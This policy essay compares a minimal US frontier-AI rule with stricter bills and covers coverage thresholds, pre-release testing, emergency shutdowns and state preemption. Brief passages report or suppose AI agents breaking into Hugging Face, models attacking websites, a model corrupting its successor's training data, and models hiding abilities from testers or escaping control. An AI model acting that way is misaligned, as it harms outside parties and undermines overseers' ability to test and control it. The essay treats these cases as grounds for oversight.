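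Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Spending is easier to check than operations, and the list of frontier companies changes more slowly than the list of frontier models. A company would also stay covered between releases, so the law could address poor security or risky internal deployment without anyone first having to decide whether an update counted as a new model.

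A trigger based directly on dangerous abilities would give companies a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring a company under the law. This is a drawback even though such a trigger sounds more precise.

A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. But courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and such a split would be easy to notice among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. A more serious problem is that the threshold exempts start-ups regardless of what their models can do, and developers who spend less may eventually build models that are behind the frontier but still dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those models.

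### Duties that grow with the company

The original FRONTIER Act combines these approaches. A developer that crosses the 10^26 threshold enters the lowest of three tiers, and its spending and revenue determine whether it moves up to heavier duties. The bill counts affiliates together, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules by splitting up. A company that grows into the middle tier has at least 90 days to publish its safety plan, so it doesn't break the law as soon as it enters that tier.

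Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says that tying coverage to research spending lets small innovators build products instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape". King broadly agrees but thinks either high spending or high revenue should be enough to put a company in the top tier. King also wants a model that scores high enough on a test of dangerous abilities to count as a frontier model, however little computation it took. If the government ran that test on released models, a developer could not avoid the law by not testing its own models.

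Trahan published an outline of a revised version on November 19, without Obernolte as a formal partner. The revision mainly changes how the bill treats state laws. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it still relies on independent verifiers and is the least prescriptive of the three main frontier bills now before Congress, with no binding federal safety standards.

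Neither version is a minimal rule. The original requires verifiers to judge whether a developer has reduced a model's risks enough for its expected benefits to outweigh them. That question is so broad that two competent verifiers could easily disagree about it. They would be less likely to disagree about whether a developer had run a test or could shut its model down.

### Which dangers count

A short list of dangers keeps the number of tests manageable. The original FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

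- by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that is not publicly available
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or extortion, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out biased hiring software, bad medical advice to one patient and a fall in a company's share price. It also leaves out information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than another AI model. In the June dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic's best argument was that rival models could find the same software flaws, which would not have been enough under this definition.

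The words "single incident" keep the definition narrow, but they also exclude large losses spread across many incidents. If agents stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies in unrelated attacks, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold.

Vague wording does more damage when it triggers a shutdown than when it triggers a report. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report "loss of control" of a model as an incident but doesn't define the term. A developer that is unsure can send a report, which takes a few hours of staff time. The AI Kill Switch Act uses a similarly vague concept as grounds for a shutdown order, and a mistaken order could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Drafters can therefore use broad terms in a reporting duty but should use precise ones for anything that stops a product.

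### Publication, permission and the clock

A law's effect on speed depends most on whether it requires developers to test a model, publish a report on it or pass a test. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the original FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish a report on a model's abilities and risks before or when it releases the model. The developer may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Nobody has to approve the report, so it adds no wait. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues describe as putting the Trump administration's current practice into law.

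If lawmakers want officials to examine models before release, a deadline helps only if the law says what happens when it passes. Developers would be best protected if they could then release the model unless the government had gone to court. The law would also have to say what starts the review period, as American merger law shows. The government has 30 days to review most large deals, but it can demand more information, and the companies then have to supply it and wait again, which can take many months. An AI law could start the period when the developer provides access to the model and a fixed list of documents, and allow at most one short extension.

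If models are released automatically when a testing deadline passes, a testing centre with too few staff won't delay developers, but it will expose the public to models it hasn't examined.

A ban on licensing would stop officials from turning a review into a permit requirement. A ban in a statute would bind agencies generally, unlike the similar clause in Trump's June order, though Congress could repeal it later. The ban would also rule out the MONITOR Act's approach, so lawmakers who think some models should never be released would have to give up the power to block them or vote against the bill.

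### Small mistakes and large fines

A narrow rule can still frighten companies if a clerical error could ruin them. The FRONTIER Act allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a company that published its plan 30 days late could in theory owe $30 million. Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, is gentler because it requires the state attorney general to give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

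The right to correct a mistake should cover paperwork, such as a missing page in a report, but not the two main duties, testing and the emergency stop. A company that skips a test may not run it until the model has been in use for two months. If the company has published the weights by then, it can't fix any problems the test finds.

According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the commerce secretary would also have to give notice and time to fix a danger before issuing an emergency order, unless the danger was too urgent to wait.

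### How a narrow rule widens

An agency can widen a law by redefining whom it covers, and the AI Kill Switch Act would allow this through yearly updates. Under the original FRONTIER Act, which is much stricter, officials may raise the thresholds but never lower them. They must consider raising them at least every two years and give 180 days' notice of a change.

King thinks this protection goes too far, because better methods may let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computation. Winter and Bullock likewise want an agency to define "frontier model" and keep the definition current, since Congress can take many months to change a threshold. Both concerns are reasonable, but a company deciding whether to enter the market would have good reason to fear a threshold that officials can lower at will. A compromise would let the agency lower the threshold for one year, after which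 the old one would return unless Congress adopted the change.

The FRONTIER Act would let officials keep adding to the work each company must do, even though rule-making could only reduce the number of companies covered. Officials would set minimum requirements for safety plans and review those requirements at least once a year. The bill lists subjects that the requirements must cover but does not stop officials from adding more. A minimal rule could prevent this by listing companies' duties in the statute and barring agencies from adding to them.

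Of the ways officials could widen a narrow rule, informal pressure is the hardest to prevent. In June, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, though no regulation required it to. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to state its reasons, and Congress would receive a copy. But an official could give some other reason for a restriction, or ask the company informally without issuing an order. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of the legislation would have ordered a study of "jawboning", meaning private pressure by officials on companies.

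A stronger clause would require officials to record every request to delay or change a model and send the record to Congress. It could also bar them from punishing a company that refuses. A company with large government contracts might still hesitate to refuse, and no wording is likely to change that.

### Expiry dates

That earlier draft, published in June, would have ended both its main duties and its override of state laws after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An expiry date forces Congress to look at the evidence again. It also protects companies from a rule that has become pointless but was never repealed.

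Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year override of state law at a panel in December. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Three years before he spoke, OpenAI's best model was a version of GPT-4. His objection applies equally to a federal testing duty with no end date.

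The federal duties and the override of state rules should expire on the same date. If the duties lapsed first, nobody could require testing. If the override lapsed first, companies would have to follow the federal rule and every new state rule together.

Emergency orders need much shorter limits. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. Even so, 45 days is more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline. At $150 million a day, the figure in the earlier shutdown example, a 45-day shutdown would cost $6.75 billion.

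### One national rule or many

A federal law can preempt state laws on the same subject as a ceiling, which replaces both weaker and stronger ones, or as a floor, which leaves the stronger ones in place.

In October, Senator Cantwell proposed federal standards and independent audits to confirm, before release, that a model meets them, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Cato's Londono (2026) replied in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry, but only as a single statute that overrides state law. Otherwise, he argues, the country gets a patchwork of rules that is costly, confusing and self-defeating. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) reports that his colleague Jennifer Huddleston fears such a patchwork would disrupt innovation at a critical time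 for American competitiveness.

The size of the patchwork of state AI laws is disputed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* cites a count of 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025, only 33 of which regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. CCIA also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

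The patchwork is even smaller for frontier safety, where only three states have laws and most of the wording matches. The laws differ in details such as how fast a company must report an incident, so a company covered by both California's law and New York's will in practice follow New York's shorter deadline. *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, by the commentator lockestep1776, calls this a good reason for a national rule, because New York's legislature ends up setting the standard for a company based in Palo Alto. The complaint about who gets to decide is fair, but it doesn't show that the extra cost is large.

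The original FRONTIER Act barred states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It did not cover shutdown duties, so California could apparently still have required a kill switch. A minimal rule meant to be the only one of its kind would have to explicitly bar states from adding their own testing and shutdown duties.

The revised bill sets a minimum standard, so state laws that protect people more would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who decides which laws those are. If a state required developers to publish every successful jailbreak, both researchers and criminals would learn more, and a court would have to decide whether the law protected people more than the bill does.

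People who want strong safety rules can accept a federal law that stops states from going further, if the law itself is substantial enough. When the White House proposed overriding state laws in March, thezvi objected in *The Federal AI Policy Framework* that the plan "replaces them with essentially nothing" on the most important risks. One compromise is to let states help enforce a federal rule. Under the original FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue for penalties under the federal rule. Companies would have one set of duties, and states could still enforce them if a federal administration lost interest. However, 50 attorneys general could interpret the same rule differently.

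### Building capacity before regulating

Winter and Bullock put less weight on getting the first rule right. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend very large sums on the ability to regulate well later. That means hiring experts, setting up secure ways to receive information, requiring companies to report on their models, and protecting employees who reveal dangers. They reason that nobody can predict which rules advanced AI will need, but any sensible rule will need competent people to run it, and assembling them takes years. The cost would fall mainly on taxpayers, so development would barely slow.

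The Fable 5 suspension supports part of this argument, since a better-prepared government might have asked for the narrower filter on the first day.

Winter and Bullock understate how much work reporting would take, though the burden is still small. They describe the Biden-era reporting proposal as about five companies sending one email every few months, while the Commerce Department's estimate was about 333 hours of work a year for each company.

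It is harder to decide how long to wait before regulating. Their essay appeared in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They accept that regulation should follow once a serious danger is clear, and suggest conditional rules that take effect only when a stated event occurs. A testing requirement of this kind could start with cyberattacks, where the evidence is already strong, and extend to another danger once government testers had shown that a released model posed it. This would keep the rule narrow, but the first model to pose each new danger would reach the public without a required test for it.

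### A sample rule

The rule below combines these choices. It imposes only two duties, testing and an emergency stop, and its other clauses limit how far those duties can extend.

| Clause | Strongest objection |
|---|---|
| The rule covers a company that, with its affiliates, spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the past year. Adapting another company's model does not count. | A developer that trains cheaply could build a dangerous model and remain exempt. |
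| Tests must look for help with weapons capable of mass harm, for serious cyberattacks and for escape from human control. | Many smaller harms can add up to a disaster without any of them meeting the definition. |
| The company tests each model before releasing it or putting it to work internally, and keeps the records. | The company can release a model that did badly. |
| The company can stop every copy it runs, and proves it in a yearly drill. | Published or stolen weights stay out of reach. |
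| On release day the company publishes its methods, the number of trials and the main results. It gives sensitive details only to government testers. | The company writes its own summary, and few outsiders can check it. |
| Government testers may examine the model for up to 30 days while the company does its own tests. The company may then release it. | An understaffed office may miss a danger, and the public may mistake the end of the 30 days for approval. |
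| No official may use this rule to require a licence or punish a company for refusing an informal request. Emergency orders need a separate law. | Officials could find a serious danger and have no quick way to act. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, wants governments to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent. |
| A company has 30 days to correct a paperwork error. It has no such grace period for a skipped test or a broken stop. | Companies may neglect paperwork until somebody complains. |
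| The agency may raise the spending line. If it lowers the line, the change lapses after a year unless Congress adopts it. The agency may not add duties. | Dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper developers faster than Congress can respond. |
| States may enforce this rule but may not add their own testing or shutdown duties for the same companies. Their other laws stand. | If the federal rule proves too weak, no state can try a better one. |
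| The duties and the limit on state laws both end after three years unless Congress renews them. | The rule could lapse through deadlock just when people need it most. |

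## Is a minimal rule enough to prevent serious harm?

A rule that barely slows development might also do little to prevent a catastrophe. Critics who want stricter laws object mainly that a minimal rule takes effect too late. A test before release can come months after a model has become dangerous, and an emergency stop can come after the damage is done.

### Danger before release

Besides the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test, unreleased models also attacked government websites in Australia and the United States, according to *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026). The paper cites a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong. A law that applied only at release would not have required precautions in those experiments.

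A testing duty could add to the risk, because it would require more companies to run such experiments. The rule could also require secure test environments, but MacCarthy and Beier doubt that this would be enough, since a sufficiently capable model might escape from the best environment anyone can build today. They would prefer companies to avoid dangerous experiments until control methods catch up, but a company that did so alone could fall behind its rivals.

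AI that helps build its own successor is a bigger worry. In full recursive self-improvement, an AI system would repeatedly improve its own code, design and training, and develop the next system without human involvement. No company has announced reaching this point, but METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which has made the possibility harder to dismiss.

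Suppose a developer finishes training model A on January 1 and starts using it for research the same day. It tests A in March, before a planned release on April 1. If the test reveals that A has been inserting flaws into the training data for its successor, model B, A will have been influencing B for more than two months. The developer could withhold A, keep training B on the tainted data, and still comply with a law that covers only releases.

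The sample rule requires the test before internal use, which would move the test to January. The rule would not limit how much of the research the developer then handed to A, or how quickly B followed.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable but wants the law to limit how soon a developer can use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the wait would be about 60 to 90 days and that a regulator could extend it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and make the model's behaviour more reliable.

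The wait would give people time to examine each model but still allow very fast progress. Even if AI could build a successor instantly, 90-day waits would limit developers to about four generations a year, 60-day waits to about six and 14-day waits to about 26. If each generation doubled the speed of research, research would be 16 times as fast after four generations and 64 times as fast after six. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI similarly objects that Amodei's plan would let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement.

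### False confidence

An emergency stop doesn't help against an attack that ends before anyone notices it, or against copies of the AI running elsewhere. Good test results can also make people less careful.

Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous. Tests catch five, and the developers hold those back, so harm should fall by half. But if customers trust tested models enough to connect them to twice as many sensitive systems, each of the five dangerous models that passed might do twice the damage, and total harm would be the same as with no tests.

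Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, criticize Amodei's proposal to let officials block models. They argue that nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval could let companies continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams reports. A minimal rule involves no official approval, so it should create less false confidence, as long as companies can't advertise a completed test as a certificate of safety.

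Government testing is riskier if it ends at a deadline whether or not it is finished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework of this kind, in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate each model but could not block it. The institute concludes that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

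### What weak rules are worth to people who fear the worst

Some people who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence also support weak rules. They don't expect such rules to prevent human extinction directly. An AI capable of killing everyone could probably also fool its testers, and a law that could force a company to abandon a dangerous model would no longer be weak. They value weak rules mainly for what governments and the public would learn from them, and they expect some of these rules to achieve more than others.

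| Rule | How it could help | How much to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Show officials what models can do, and provide measurements that a stricter law could use | More than most weak rules, though a test doesn't make a model safe |
| Incident reports | Bring frightening accidents to light | Less than tests, because a warning may never come or may come too late |
| Published safety plans | Let outsiders press companies to improve | Little, since most leading companies already publish them |
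| Protection for whistleblowers | Exposes dangerous conduct inside companies | A small gain at almost no cost |
| A government standards body | Spreads good practice and prepares an agency for later duties | Mostly groundwork |
| Notice of large training runs | Tells officials who is training what | Very little, unless another law restricts training |
| Protection of weights from theft | Stops rivals from catching up by stealing, which eases the pressure to race | Potentially a lot, but effective security would be too demanding to count as a weak rule |
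| Limits on chip exports | Slow down foreign developers | Some, but American companies would still race each other |

These are judgements about politics and technology, not measurements. They suggest that the testing requirement in a minimal rule is one of the better weak measures, though its main value is in preparing for stronger ones.

Weak rules also have drawbacks for these campaigners. A group that spends a year working on a modest bill can't spend that year on a strong one, though just endorsing the modest bill takes little effort. Politicians may lose interest in AI safety once they have passed a law on it.

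Little evidence supports the hope that small laws lead to larger ones. Psychologists have studied a similar idea in individuals, the foot-in-the-door effect, in which a person who agrees to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a big one. Beaman and four colleagues reviewed 15 years of this research in 1983 and found mixed results, including some in the opposite direction. Experiments on individuals are also a poor guide to what a legislature will do.

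### Does speed make a country safer?

Many lawmakers want AI rules to stay weak because they fear that stronger ones would help China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". It treats every extra month of speed as worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that it depends on three false assumptions:

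- **A lead will last.** The gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
- **Rules seriously slow innovation.** Clear rules can reduce uncertainty, and Abiri credits environmental standards with helping to create the carmakers Tesla and BYD.
- **Speed brings security.** Without safeguards, AI makes disinformation and cyberattacks easier now, could spread the ability to make biological weapons later, and could eventually leave people with systems they can't control.

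If every country sacrifices its safeguards for a lead that disappears within months, all of them end up less safe and none stays ahead.

The first point is strong, but it weakens the case for strict national rules. If Chinese developers catch up within months, a dangerous ability that American law holds back will soon appear abroad. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* makes this argument against blocking models permanently, and estimates that chip shortages and American efforts to stop distillation will delay Chinese companies by a year at most. That delay could still be valuable if banks and hospitals used it to repair their software.

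Abiri overstates the second point. Abiri writes in the abstract that investment flows toward regulated markets, but venture-capital deals in the EU fell by about a quarter relative to American ones after GDPR took effect. Abiri also cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is better evidence that modest rules do little economic harm than that they speed up innovation.

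The third point is the most persuasive, because an epidemic that began with help from an American model could kill Americans too. But it is an argument against having no safeguards, so a supporter of a minimal rule could accept nearly all of it.

### What stricter proposals would add

Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verifiers would do the testing, according to Hashim and colleagues, so a developer could not release a model that failed. Schiff thinks voluntary safeguards can't hold because of "too much profit motive" and a collective-action problem, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) also wants mandatory vetting to determine whether models are safe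 to release.

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball objects that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one licensing body to understand, and that licensing would concentrate too much power. Approval at release would also come no earlier than the test a minimal rule requires, so by itself it would do nothing about model A's months of internal work.

The SAFE AI Act would deal with that problem. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Act's sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, who said developers should "show they've done their homework" before wide release, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline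 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The draft would also make developers liable when a model takes unintended actions against outsiders, which would give a company in Hugging Face's position a clearer claim for compensation. CAISI could require developers to limit how fast their models improve and to maintain a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

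Most of these measures would not start for 18 months, although the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. A developer that releases a model every four months would release four models in those 18 months.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that supports the AI Kill Switch Act, wants the government to set binding standards for companies' safety plans. The group's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would test their models and inspect their practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. The standards could change, but not in ways that reduced the margin of safety.

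The plan is especially detailed on automated research. Every quarter, each developer would confidentially report how much of its computing power went to research that AI did on its own, and how much of the results a person had checked. It would also report any major change within four business days. These reports would give officials some chance of noticing rapid self-improvement, which a test at release could easily miss.

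ARI would also let officials halt a model or its development in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Another provision could slow companies much more. If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would stop until they settled the dispute.

The bill proposed by Sanders and Casar would go furthest. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set up safeguards, according to Kyler (2026), in *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort*. Sanders compares the situation to racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. A ban doesn't depend on testers recognizing a dangerous model, which is a great advantage if no test can do so. But this ban would bind only developers within reach of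 American law. Kyler, an environmental campaigner who finds the bills promising, argues that the whole world would have to take part. Amodei opposes even a pause, partly because he fears that an authoritarian state would then build powerful AI first.

### The case for starting small

Defenders of a minimal rule reply that a stricter law would need information and skills the government doesn't yet have. Test records from every large developer would show which dangers were growing and which tests were worth running. An even smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop later models on their own. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed by then.

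Regular testing would also give officials practice. ARI acknowledges that there is no healthy market in independent verifiers yet, so under its plan the government would do all the examinations at first. An agency that had already tested frontier models for two years would be better prepared for that work. The agency would learn much less from a testing duty that came without money for testers.

A small rule might also pass sooner. In September, Warner said that a set of safety protocols was "the only thing" Congress could achieve in the short term, according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, thought that disclosure and outside audits could move quickly because both large developers and safety advocates supported them, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. But he also said that no serious AI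 bill had reached the House floor. One senator stopped even Kennedy's very modest kill-switch bill. Lieu still hopes to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Lawmakers can strengthen a bill later, and they recently did. Obernolte and Trahan published a broad draft on June 4 and introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes how the Act added an emergency authority and overrode fewer state laws than the draft. LawAI opposed the June draft as written, but said a similar bill with somewhat stronger federal powers and a narrower override of state laws would be "an excellent first step".

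### Would the minimum become the maximum?

A first step is less attractive if it prevents a second. Suppose a minimal rule could start in six months and would remove 10% of each year's risk, while a stricter law could start in two years and would remove 40%. Over ten years:

- the minimal rule alone removes 10% × 9.5 = 0.95 years' worth of risk
- the stricter law alone removes 40% × 8 = 3.2
- the minimal rule followed by the stricter law removes 0.15 + 3.2 = 3.35

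If the stricter law has a 50% chance of passing when Congress does nothing first, waiting for it removes 1.6 years' worth of risk on average. Passing the minimal rule first is better as long as the stricter law still has at least a 27% chance afterwards. If the stricter law would otherwise have an 80% chance, the minimum chance needed afterwards rises to 67%. So there is good reason to worry about a weak law if Congress seems nearly ready to pass a strong one, but much less if a strong one seems unlikely.

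Not all companies have stopped at the legal minimum so far. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate one of its own. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, treats this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real". Keeping both also shows that the legal minimum didn't replace Anthropic's own policy. But California can apparently enforce only the first document, and Anthropic can weaken the second when it likes.

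After passing a minimal rule, Congress could also decide that it had dealt with the matter. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, Hashim feared in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the bill would close the policy window. Within seven weeks, Congress had three stronger proposals to consider. That is encouraging, but Anthropic's draft never became law, so this doesn't show what lawmakers would do after passing a weak bill.

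Lawmakers sometimes build on a modest law quickly and sometimes wait decades. California added a framework for independent audits a year after SB 53, but Congress kept the 1938 drug law's basic approach until the thalidomide disaster 24 years later. Even a modest law can also take years to implement. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, officials had still not settled which incidents counted.

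For now, voters are likely to keep Congress's attention on AI. In one exit poll in November, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Some of these voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about dangerous models.

Preempting state laws is the surest way to turn a federal minimum into a maximum. Amodei now says a federal law should mainly set a floor and leave states free to go further in most areas, and Lieu would reject a bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling. Bullock doubts Anthropic's sincerity because the only federal bill it had promoted would have overridden some state laws. The sample rule's limit on state laws carries the same risk, though only for three years unless Congress renews it.

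### Which dangers a minimal rule would reduce

A minimal rule works best when a danger is visible before release, the model runs on computers the developer controls, and the developer is willing to act. The ratings below are rough judgements based on those conditions.

| Danger | What the rule could do | Likely reduction |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer releases a model without looking for dangerous abilities | Makes the developer look and keep a record | Large |
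| Criminals misuse a model that the developer hosts | Finds weak safeguards and lets the developer cut off access | Moderate |
| A released agent misbehaves on the developer's servers | Makes sure the stop works, if somebody notices in time | Moderate |
| A developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model | Warns the developer first, but doesn't forbid publication | Small |
| A model escapes during training or testing | Helps only if the stop covers internal models | Small |
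| A model hides its abilities or aims from testers | Catches clumsy attempts | Very small |
| AI rapidly builds more capable AI | At most, requires a test of each new model | Very small |
| Thieves or foreign developers run a dangerous model beyond the law's reach | Nothing | None |

People disagree about whether a minimal rule is enough partly because they fear different harms. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to MacCarthy and Beier. Anyone who shares that estimate will care most about deceptive models and runaway self-improvement, and a minimal rule does very little about either. Warner calls talk of extinction "over the top" and worries about swarms of agents taking over a bank, a water system or a hospital. A minimal rule could do more about those takeovers if the agents were still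 running on computers their developer could switch off.
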